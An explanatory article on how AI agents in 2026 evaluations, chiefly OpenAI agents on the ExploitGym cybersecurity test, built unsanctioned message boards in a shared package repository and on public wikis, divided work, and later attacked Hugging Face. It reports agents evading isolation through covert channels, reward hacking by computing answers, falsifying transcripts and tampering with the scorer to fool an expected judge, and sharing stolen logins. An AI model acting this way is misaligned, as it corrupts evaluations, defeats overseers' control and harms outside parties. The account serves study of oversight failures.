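# Whether AI agents that share a message board during a test form teams to raise their scores

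## What agent tests, scorers and shared message boards are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a written task and replies with an action, such as a computer command. Software runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then chooses its next action. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on how much work it may do. Companies and researchers test agents to find out what a model can do, usually running many at once but separately. Sometimes the agents can leave messages for one another, either because the testers provided a place for them or because the separation between agents failed. Some agents then form teams, divide the work and help one another pass. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built their own message board.

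### How a test works

A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from launch to submission or cut-off. Before a run can start, the testers need a written task, a computer for the agent to work on, a budget that caps how much work it may do, and a scorer, which is the program or model that decides whether the answer passes. In OpenAI's usual setup, described in its technical report on the July case, each run gets its own container, a walled-off virtual computer with a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a tool for installing software. Internet access varies by test.

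Budgets vary considerably, which changes what a test measures. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) stopped each run after two hours in *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the cybersecurity test OpenAI was running in July. When they allowed six hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, while the company's stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was still solving new tasks well after two hours. OpenAI set a range of budgets in July, and many agents ran for several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

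The simplest scorer compares the submitted answer with the right one. It doesn't check how the agent got there, so it allows reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the work the task's designers had in mind. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trial and error to maximise a reward. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the model finds a route to the reward that its trainers never intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example of a program that played a boat-racing game and collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Most reward hacks are modest, such as looking up the answer on a public website, but OpenAI found a more serious case in which an agent assigned to recreate a piece of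 software broke through its testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. To catch reward hacking, testers can add a scorer that reads the transcript, which is the record of the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning.

Testers launch runs in parallel to save time. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged about 70 minutes per task, so a single pass through the test would take about six weeks if done one run at a time. Testers also repeat tasks to compare models and budgets, and because an agent that fails a task once may pass it on another try. OpenAI's July experiments used tens of thousands of agents, some of which were given the same task.

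In most of its training and testing, OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated from one another. This is partly for containment, because an agent that can reach other systems can damage them. Isolation also keeps scores meaningful, because a pass rate measures what a single agent can do only if each pass is that agent's own work. If one agent solves a task and posts the answer where fifty others with the same task can read it, the results will show fifty-one passes, but only one is evidence of ability.

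Complete isolation is hard to maintain because agents need things from outside their containers. OpenAI's agents often had to install software packages, and the company did not want them to download packages from the public internet. It therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package storage service, which all the containers shared. METR notes that Artifactory does not keep different users' activity apart, so one agent could see traces of what others had installed. Agents can use any place where one can write and another can read to exchange messages, even if it was built for something else. In July, the agents wrote messages in directory names.

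### Boards that testers provide and boards that agents improvise

A message board can be any shared place where agents leave text or files for other agents to read, such as a chat tool, a common folder or a list of file names. The conclusions we can draw about agents from how they use a board depend on who set it up and what the agents had heard about it.

Sometimes testers supply a board and tell the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains and deploys systems of this kind, in which a model delegates parts of a task to other agents and they communicate through a collaboration tool. Because teamwork is part of the assignment, testers can learn little from it about what the agents would do unasked, but they can still measure whether the team does better than an agent working alone.

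An experimenter can also tell agents that a board exists and how to post on it, without asking them to use it or to help one another. If an agent then interrupts its own task to answer another's question, it does so without being instructed to. This arrangement is therefore better for studying what agents are inclined to do, though an agent may take the board's presence as a hint that somebody expects it to post.

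In July 2026 the agents had no message board and no permission to communicate. They had to notice that a channel was possible, work out how to write to it and recognise other agents' messages. Such a board is unsanctioned, and its use shows that agents will communicate even where their testers meant to prevent it, though not that they do so without any prompting. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, so an agent that isn't told to cooperate may still have learned to. METR adds that once agents reached the board, they received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions.

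### Coordination, cooperation at a cost and collusion

Coordination means that agents adjust what they do to what other agents do or say. It need not be generous or dishonest. In the July case, one agent read in another's notes that a server's source code had already been inspected, and concluded in its reasoning that it could skip that check. The exchange saved some work and took little effort from either agent.

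Other help puts the helper's own task at risk. In July, several agents volunteered to take down their own target, the program their task required them to attack, to test whether an easier version would load in its place. If the test failed, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task, but the other agents on the board would have learned something. METR calls these trials self-risking experiments. It is unclear how much the volunteers sacrificed, because the agents who recruited them looked for those with little budget left, and some volunteers already expected to fail.

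Collusion is coordination against the rules or interests of the people running the test. Within an hour of the first message on the main July board, an agent posted a suggestion for calculating the secret answer to any task without solving it, and another agent later confirmed on the board that the method worked. This was also an attempt at reward hacking, which an agent can do alone. Agents can also collude without reward hacking. METR found that many messages in the board's early hours came from agents looking together for genuine solutions. This would have been ordinary teamwork if the testers had provided the board for that purpose, but it broke the rules of the test because they intended the agents to work alone.

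### ExploitGym

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is an attack that uses it. An input that crashes a program reveals a flaw but can be far from a working exploit, because an attacker usually wants the program to run commands of the attacker's choosing. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a vulnerability into an exploit. Academic researchers designed the test, with feedback from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and built it from real flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed. Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 concern the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

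For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it does not receive the fix, which would reveal the cause of the flaw. The agent attacks a running copy of the program, the target, on a separate machine, and can reset the target to a clean state and try again. To prove that it broke in, the agent submits a flag, a secret string of characters that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

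To count a captured flag as a pass, Wang and colleagues also require that the agent broke in through the flaw named in the task. A second AI agent judges this by reading the transcript and the finished exploit. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but earned only 120 passes, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and earned 157. In the remaining cases, the agents had found another way in. The judges seem dependable on this narrow question. In 58 cases labelled by human experts, a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 56.

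With the standard defences of modern software switched off, GPT-5.5 passed 120 tasks (13 percent) and Mythos Preview passed 157 (17 percent), the two best results. When the researchers switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that agents had passed, GPT-5.5 passed 21 of its 120 again and Mythos Preview passed 45 of its 157.

OpenAI's own version of the test had no such judge. Its scorer checked the flag but not how the agent had obtained it. The agents in July did not know this. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to examine their transcripts, and much of what they did later makes sense only given that expectation.

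An agent can fail a task on ExploitGym because it is not good enough or because the task has no solution. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every flaw they collected, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. A flaw may only crash the program, for example. The agent that started the main July board concluded that its task was hopeless because the program discarded the faulty code's output without using it.

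METR relays an estimate from the ExploitGym team that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the permitted flaw. This figure is an informed guess rather than a count, and it is not in the team's paper. It appears to come from an email exchange reported in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a Substack newsletter post, in which the team put the solvable share at 60 to 70 percent with the standard defences off. The impossible share would probably be higher with the defences on, and it is unclear from the post which setting OpenAI used.

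Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. That is fewer than the number of supposedly unsolvable tasks, probably because the judge was missing. Without it, OpenAI's scorer would accept a flag that an agent captured on an impossible task through some other flaw. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board.

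Agents respond to a hopeless task in different ways. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged the flaw unexploitable and stopped early. A few other agents made the same judgment but looked for new ways into the target, working alone and without a message board.

### The July 2026 case in brief

OpenAI began launching the ExploitGym runs on 7 July 2026. Of the tens of thousands of agents in those runs, about 1,200 used the main unsanctioned message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which began on 11 July. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased internal research model from OpenAI, which METR calls HPIM. Nearly all the others ran on OpenAI's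 publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are estimates by METR, which relied heavily on other AI agents to produce them.

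## How isolated agents find each other and start a message board

The main July board began when an agent that could not do its task asked for help. METR used the transcripts and the messages to work out how the agent got to that point. Hundreds of other agents took the same first steps, but by then a board already existed for them to find.

### From a hopeless task to a request for help

In July, many agents with impossible tasks used their remaining budget to look for a way to cheat. Because ExploitGym uses flaws in existing software, stuck agents would often try to download a different version of the program or look online for instructions on attacking it. Both approaches led them to the shared package repository, one of the few things they could reach outside their containers.

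Agents that looked through the repository found traces of requests they had not made and inferred that other agents were running at the same time. In METR's paraphrase, one of them reasoned that it could see the paths other users had fetched and that this was important.

PHASEONE10841, which named itself after its task, first treated the repository as a possible source of leaked code or other useful information. It discovered that it could write there and made some test entries to find out whether this would help it cheat. In the roughly seven hours before it sent a message, it concluded that its task was impossible and noticed how many other agents were using the repository. It reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and that it could leave messages for them.

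At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, the agent posted "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The first part identifies the program and the flaw. "No consumer" means no other part of the program used the faulty code's output, and "seek idea" is a request for ideas.

PHASEONE10841 could have written this hours earlier, but it had no reason to ask and no evidence that anyone would read the question. The time budget also mattered, because PHASEONE10841 would not have posted anything under the two-hour limit used in ExploitGym's own experiments. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the board the longer it let them work, and that participation could also rise with the difficulty of the task. This may be because agents turn to forbidden methods as the permitted ones fail, or because a longer run gives them more time to come across the board. OpenAI's figures do not separate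 these two explanations.

### The first six hours

Other agents quickly found PHASEONE10841's message and immediately worked out how to post their own. One reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another reasoned that there might be hundreds of agents running in parallel, some of them on the same task as itself, and that it should make use of this.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The board gained only 23 agents in the second three hours, and posting fell from about 400 messages an hour to about 255, probably because most of the stuck agents searching the repository that evening had already joined. METR found that many more joined after OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and that the rate of posting peaked on 11 July. The eventual total of about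 1,200 agents therefore depended a good deal on OpenAI's launch schedule and doesn't show that agents recruited one another at a steady rate.

Joining a board takes much less insight than starting one. PHASEONE10841 had to infer from indirect signs that it had potential readers, while later agents could see messages and answers, sometimes about their own task. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. For example, V8REG told V8BIGINT392B that its own task was impossible and asked for details of research that might apply to it. Exchanges like this gave newcomers evidence that a question might get an answer.

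When PHASEONE10841 saw the other messages, it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously and that they were a collective. METR thinks it did not fully understand its own part in inspiring those messages. An agent's written reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to how a board started, even when that agent started it.

### Why very short messages were enough

PHASEONE10841's request doesn't explain the test, the problem or the sort of idea that would help. METR's investigators often saw agents immediately understand messages this bare, although they had thought other agents might struggle to understand this one without more context. The investigators suggest that the agents already shared the missing context because they were copies of the same model, or of similar models, working on the same or similar tasks.

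The task alone supplies much of the context an agent needs to understand another agent's message. An agent working on ExploitGym has to turn a particular flaw into a working attack, so it can see why it would be a problem if nothing used the faulty code's output. If it is stuck too, it may have been thinking about a similar obstacle. It could also help if the writer and reader are copies of the same model, because they will tend to abbreviate in the same way.

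It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed, because most agents on the board shared both. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for contact with the main board, 1,074 came from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol agents, about a tenth of the set, were therefore reading a board on which a different model had probably written most of the messages. This suggests that agents can take part without being identical copies, though both models came from OpenAI and may have shared much of their training. METR did not test its explanation by showing the same messages to unrelated models.

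### The board that came five hours earlier

Other agents had the idea of messaging before PHASEONE10841 did. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, they were already exchanging messages elsewhere in the shared package repository, by a different method. METR estimates that this board started about five hours before the main one and found that PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. The messages METR quotes from the earlier board are about ways to calculate the tasks' secret answers, but METR could not date them, so agents may have written them after the main board was running.

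Agents later used other places as well, including an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository in this period. When the company shut down the messaging on 20 July, its responders disabled 311 sections of the repository that agents had used to communicate.

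Agents came up with the idea twice within hours, apparently without contact, so the July board probably did not depend on one unusual agent. If PHASEONE10841 had run out of budget that afternoon, the others would still have had somewhere to write. The two inventions are much weaker evidence about AI agents in general than two inventions by unrelated models would be, because copies of one model with similar tasks, the same tools and the same obstacle are likely to have similar ideas. They do show that removing one board or one agent is unlikely to stop the behaviour, as OpenAI had already removed a board two days before.

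### Improvised boards from May to July

OpenAI traces the practice back to May, when agents were leaving notes during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. While trying to reach them, the agent happened to leave a file of its own in the package repository.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding such notes in the repository. They added their own requests, and over time the notes became a message board.

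PHASEONE10841 did something similar two months later, but the May tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so the behaviour is not limited to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also found cases in training where an agent started a board unintentionally. The agent would write a note in a shared place to remind itself of something later, or to see how a system worked. Another agent would find the note and sometimes infer that other agents were present and that it could use the same place to collaborate with them.

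By late June, agents were using the repository to help one another across tasks. METR read a transcript from 26 June in which an agent found what it called a bulletin board, where another agent seemed to be coordinating work.

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders investigating a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were exchanging messages through the repository. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy agent activity made the repository unavailable late on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. On 6 July, the company restricted what agents could do in the repository and switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why the communication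 mattered.

The wipe had little lasting effect. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the earliest runs in METR's records began at around 21:00 UTC. Agents were messaging one another again by 17:00 the next day, about 20 hours later. They could not have continued the old board, because its contents were gone and they had to find a new way to leave notes.

The research-model agents behind the new board may still have learned something from the old one. OpenAI notes that they trained while the old board existed. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and erasing messages from a repository doesn't undo those changes. According to OpenAI, training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the idea of a board more obvious in July.

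OpenAI's measurements complicate this account a little. The company reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training may therefore have changed how agents used a channel more than how often they looked for one. PHASEONE10841's seven-hour delay is also some evidence against the idea that it started with a plan to build a board, but it doesn't rule out a weaker influence from training, which might not appear in an agent's written reasoning.

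If a message board survives, later agents don't have to invent one. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted some of the first group's practices. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left in the repository.

### Public wikis

While some agents were leaving notes in OpenAI's package repository, others were leaving them on public websites. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported this on 4 September 2026, after searching the internet for signs of AI agents. They attribute the messages to OpenAI agents taking a web research test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) sets out their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. It begins with test edits on 11 May, the same week as the first notes in the package repository.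 From 24 May, agents posted collections of links on DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, and in the week from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits there.

According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 different names. The number of names is only a rough guide to how many agents took part, because the agents chose their own names, so one agent could have used several or two could have picked the same one.

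Judging by the messages, these agents had a time limit rather than an impossible task, and they left answers so that others could finish sooner. On 19 June they noticed that a human moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they tried to keep the board going by making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June. Willison thinks this was probably because OpenAI shut the agents down. It resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

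Nobody has established how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. In the package repository they were bound to find one another's traces, but on the web they could have left notes in many other places. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model about this particular wiki, so new agents already knew where to look. They would then have learned something more specific than the July board required, since the old location was useless there.

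The agents may also have arrived at similar sites independently. When the investigators were deciding where to search, they asked Kimi K3, another company's model, to name forums and early wikis that agents might be able to write to. The software that DSEWiki appears to use came second in its list of wikis. General knowledge may therefore lead models to the same kind of site, but it doesn't explain why they would choose the same one of the many sites that run the software.

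Agents may also have left notes on many sites and stayed where others replied. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites that agents had used. On one of them, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to leave one another helpful links (Fortune, 2026). The mix of scattered small boards and one very large one is what we would expect from this behavior, but it is also compatible with Willison's explanation. OpenAI's training records would be the best way to decide between the two.

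### A model from another developer

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that an Anthropic model had also tried to contact other agents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, including 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them.

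A Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the login details of its own account for other agents to find, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a second-hand summary of AISI's technical findings, adds that agents in separate runs took over the account and began using a shared GitHub project as a message board. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent picked up the same login in another run. If that is right, an agent from one developer used a channel that another developer's model had opened. Unlike PHASEONE10841, the Mythos 5 agent had written out instructions, so its readers had less to work out for themselves.

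Improvised boards are therefore not confined to OpenAI's models, though it is harder to say how common they are. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The remaining 44 runs had none.

These percentages cover every kind of unsanctioned action, including attempts to deceive people and to plant malicious code, and AISI's summary doesn't count messages between agents separately. At least three runs must have been involved, because one agent left the instructions and more than one later agent used them. The runs were also not independent once agents could find what earlier ones had left. One agent that opens a channel can lead several others to use it, so the number of runs with messages would overstate how often agents think of the idea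 themselves.

The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but this is only weak evidence that they are less prone to them than GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of their runs had the same 3 percent chance of an unsanctioned action as GPT-5.6 Sol's, there would still be a better than one in four chance of seeing none. They do appear less prone to such actions than Mythos 5.

Agents could also communicate more easily from AISI's test than from OpenAI's, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In some runs the task seemed impossible, because a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The wiki agents were apparently just short of time. Together, these cases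 suggest that an impossible task makes a board more likely but isn't necessary for one.

In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems. This is plausible, because finding a channel and recognising that others might read it takes some ability. But capability is hard to separate from training in these cases. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the July activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it specifically for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. It produced nine times as many of the transcripts from the main board as GPT-5.6 Sol did. We don't know how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from the research model being more inclined to join and how much from there being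 more copies of it.

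## How agents form teams and divide work

Agents that found the July board could read what many others had written, but nobody had assigned them roles. They divided the work among themselves, first in small groups with the same task and later in projects that involved hundreds of agents. METR reconstructed this organisation from the messages and transcripts, and warns that the AI agents that did most of the analysis may have exaggerated how well coordinated the board was. Those analysis agents also searched every transcript for team structures, but the investigators had little time to read the results. The best evidence comes from message counts and from a few cases that the investigators traced from one agent to the next.

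### Agents with the same task

Agents with the same task called one another exact duplicates on the board, and some formed "exact task teams". They made good partners because anything one of them learned about the program or its flaw applied directly to the others. For example, three agents that labelled themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F exchanged messages on 10 and 11 July. METR believes the shared number identified their task.

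An agent first had to find out whether another agent's task matched its own. Agent 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 to share an attack it thought might be relevant. LIBRAW42535 replied that its task involved a different program, but offered to review 9180's work if 9180 sent the exact code version and some other details.

A team of duplicates is most useful when its task has a solution, because once one member succeeds, the others can copy it. If the task is impossible, no member can succeed, and a larger team can only find that out sooner. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had solved, so many agents had good reason to seek teammates beyond their own duplicates.

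### Agents with different tasks

Agents attacking unrelated programs still shared a scorer. They could calculate their secret answers but were afraid to submit them, because they wrongly thought a judge would check their transcripts. They called a run "poisoned" if the agent had already seen the answer it calculated. They expected the judge to look for where the answer first appeared and fail the run for it, even if the agent later staged a convincing break-in.

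A general way to fool the judge would therefore help every agent with an impossible task, whatever program it was attacking. METR sorts the attempts into three projects: replacing the target with an easier version, falsifying transcripts or logs, and interfering with the scorer. The larger projects involved dozens or hundreds of agents and together made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July.

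This teamwork was very different from the exchanges between duplicates. Two agents with the same task can share notes, but a project with a hundred members will repeat a lot of work unless someone keeps track of who is doing what.

### The handover to a coordinator

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent with the same task introduced itself. It had chosen a name to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841, but OpenAI redacted part of that name, so METR calls the agent PHASEONE[big]. It said it had a much larger budget left, asked for PHASEONE10841's full notes and promised credit and collaboration in return.

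PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. An agent's knowledge normally disappears when its run ends, but PHASEONE10841 kept its knowledge in use by giving it to an agent that would run longer.

PHASEONE[big] soon decided that the agents were making "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should delegate work. At 09:41 UTC on 9 July it divided one project with another agent. It listed the parts it would take and the parts it suggested for the other agent, and asked that agent to avoid duplication. By about 13:00 it had sent 31 assignments, nine of them for this project, and had published a report on its early findings and asked two other agents to audit it.

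Its assignments named the recipient and the job, and often which areas to leave to others. One also asked the recipient to report negative results, which could keep many other agents on the board from trying the same failed idea.

PHASEONE[big] was an important coordinator, though other agents sent most of the assignments on the board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes it as the new boss of a sprawling hierarchy. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July, and about 10 percent over the periods when it was active, which came to hundreds of assignments. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5 percent, as it became less active and other coordinators took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. These shares are rough because they compare figures from two different ways of deciding which messages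 were assignments.

Shortly before the handover, PHASEONE10841 had asked the board for Hugging Face login details, and other agents took up the search, although this does not seem to have been a priority for PHASEONE[big]. On the afternoon after the handover, PHASEONE10841 was still running and testing a tool that another agent had published. The board had several centres of activity, and a coordinator could ask other agents to do work but could not make them do it.

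### Sub-delegation, recruiters and lanes

Agents that accepted an assignment from PHASEONE[big] often passed parts of it on. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two, and agents that received an assignment did not necessarily carry it out. Still, sub-delegation helps explain how an agent that sent about a tenth of the assignments could influence a much larger share of the agents.

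A project to learn how the scorer worked shows several of these links. On 9 July an agent named 49903 suggested that agents leave behind a script that would report to the board when the scorer ran after their own runs had ended. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this, and then interest faded. PHASEONE[big] read the early reports, decided that the project mattered and put a series of agents in charge of continuing the research and recruiting volunteers. URI23816B volunteered early on 11 July, and a dozen or more agents then offered it suggestions, files and corrections for its script.

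Recruiters found volunteers for experiments that put the volunteers themselves at risk, usually among agents with little budget left. PHASEONE[big] often chose a long-running agent as recruiter. Under this division, the agents with the most time stayed available for longer projects. However, agents on the board also recruited an agent called EARLY[big] for a risky experiment, even though it had a very large budget left.

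The agents on the board divided work largely according to how much budget they had left, which task they held and what they had already found out. Most were copies of one model, so they had little reason to specialise by skill, as people in human organisations usually do.

During the attack on Hugging Face, agents often specialised in what they called "lanes", each covering one part of the work. Coordinators such as JAN183411 and LILY assigned agents to lanes, but agents also chose their own. One newcomer to the board reasoned, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane." Agents could also close a lane. When a stolen login stopped working on 13 July, one agent announced on the board that the lane was dead.

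Agents could change direction quickly without a leader's order, as the start of the attack shows. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated the result and posted it. A third, MARB051, dropped its existing project, sent out an alert and created a place on the board to organise the new work. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

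METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The analysis found an assignment or a division of labour among the motives of only 25. Most of the others had apparently read about the attack and decided to join. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, so the exact figure may be wrong, but it is consistent with agents moving towards whatever looked promising on the board.

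The coordinators were also replaceable to some extent. Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. All eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, but by 13 July an agent called CDA23 was coordinating much of what remained. The effect of losing the coordinators is hard to judge because so many of the agents they had coordinated disappeared too.

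### What the messages contained

METR sorted the board's contents by their wording, relying mainly on the word that opened each message. These are its counts for 7 to 13 July:

| Type | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | Answers, updates, alerts, suggestions | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | Questions, calls for help, requests for a review | 19,261 |
| Results | Findings, test results, offers to share or help | 6,716 |
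| Coordination | Assignments, plans, holds, vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | Signals sent by agents' scripts | 3,115 |
| Files | Programs, notes and data, each split into many entries | 5,161 |

There were about 70,300 messages, excluding files. More than half were for sharing information, more than a quarter for making requests, and only about 5 percent for coordination.

That last figure is probably too low, because the sorting rules counted an assignment as information if an agent sent it as a reply. PHASEONE[big] sent one this way when it asked another agent to look for links between Hugging Face's network and the ExploitGym targets. AI agents wrote most of the detailed rules, and the investigators did not inspect all of the rules. Another 75,169 entries fitted none of the types, though most were probably pieces of files that the rules had missed.

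Even allowing for these errors, agents seem to have used the board much more to share information than to tell one another what to do. Assignments could still have had a large effect, since a single one might occupy an agent for hours.

### Names, replies, files and mailboxes

The board was a list of directory names, so unlike an ordinary chat tool, it did not show who had written a message, notify anyone of a reply or accept attachments. OpenAI found that the agents gradually developed a protocol for sorting and addressing messages, sharing files and resolving conflicts, with each part making up for something the repository lacked.

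The agents first had to get noticed, so they began their messages with "zz". The tool they used to read the repository listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. PHASEONE10841 may have taken the idea from a repository that happened to be called "zzhacked". The next word usually gave the type of message, such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER or IDEA. Many messages also included what looks like the time of posting. For example, a note about a mailbox created at 21:13 contains the tag OS2113. Readers could use the time to judge whether a request was still worth answering.

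Agents needed names so that others could reply to them or follow up on their work. They often named themselves after their tasks, and those with the same task added letters or words to tell themselves apart. At first, METR was unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. After tracing messages back to the transcripts, it concluded that each name usually did, though agents sometimes mistook one another's identity.

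Agents addressed a message by putting the recipient's name in it, and they often ended it with a label for the answer to carry. V8REG, for example, ended a question to V8BIGINT392B by asking for a reply under "zzANSWER_V8REG". V8REG could then look for that label instead of reading the whole board. METR counted 24,778 addressed messages, more than a third of the total excluding files. It suspects the true number is much higher, because its rule recognised only some of the ways agents addressed one another.

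Files were harder to send because a directory name can hold only a limited number of characters. On the morning of 9 July, agents began converting files into text, cutting the text into numbered pieces and posting each piece as a separate entry. Many had scripts for sending and reassembling files. The average file took up nearly 190 entries, so the board contained about 1.2 million entries but only some 70,000 messages and files.

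Sharing files this way was clumsy and did not always work. METR identified 5,855 files on the board up to 19 July and could decode 4,489 of them. The other 1,366, nearly a quarter, appeared incomplete or damaged. When a transfer worked, an agent could use another agent's program without rebuilding it from a description.

Ready-made code and instructions may have influenced which discoveries spread. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify the output shown in their own transcripts before an agent called GSTX[big] announced its version on 9 July. Others adopted the version from GSTX[big], which came with code and instructions, but the investigators aren't sure that this was the reason. One of the earlier agents stopped running about 22 seconds after its success, so it had little chance to tell anyone, and the reconstructed times may also be wrong.

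As traffic grew, the list reached 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July, and agents had to go through it to find their messages. At 21:13 an agent called AIC71C created a directory as a personal mailbox and asked another agent to put its reply there, but no agent ever did.

About five hours later, 23619E had the same trouble and found the same solution, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It posted instructions for using its new inbox, and a few minutes later it tried to leave a message in an inbox for its duplicate, 23619B. That inbox didn't exist yet, so 23619E posted the message on the main list as usual. 23619B wrote to 23619E's inbox about five hours later and eventually set up its own.

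About eight hours after 23619E created its inbox, an agent named H3BLOSC created one too. About seven minutes later, another agent inspected H3BLOSC's inbox and deliberately copied the arrangement. The copy eventually held 124 entries. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

The first mailbox failed even though it was technically much the same as the later ones. A mailbox is useless until another agent writes to it, and 23619E had the advantage of a partner on the same task with a reason to keep in touch. Small teams may therefore have helped spread conventions that the whole board later used.

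The agents probably organised themselves so quickly largely because their training had covered similar problems and solutions. Inboxes, owners and sign-offs are common in human workplaces, which are presumably described at length in the models' training data, and OpenAI had also given its models some practice in teamwork.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents that shared files and computers could ruin one another's work, so they named an owner for a project or resource. Agents posted HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and GO to let them continue. An agent that planned something risky could announce it first so that others could post a VETO.

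One team used these rules carefully when an owner went missing. The team had built a modified version of a target program and stored it in the package repository, hoping that the system would load it. Agent B owned the stored copy, and the team had agreed that only one agent should write to it. The copy then vanished, and B did not respond. (The agents in this team used single letters for one another.)

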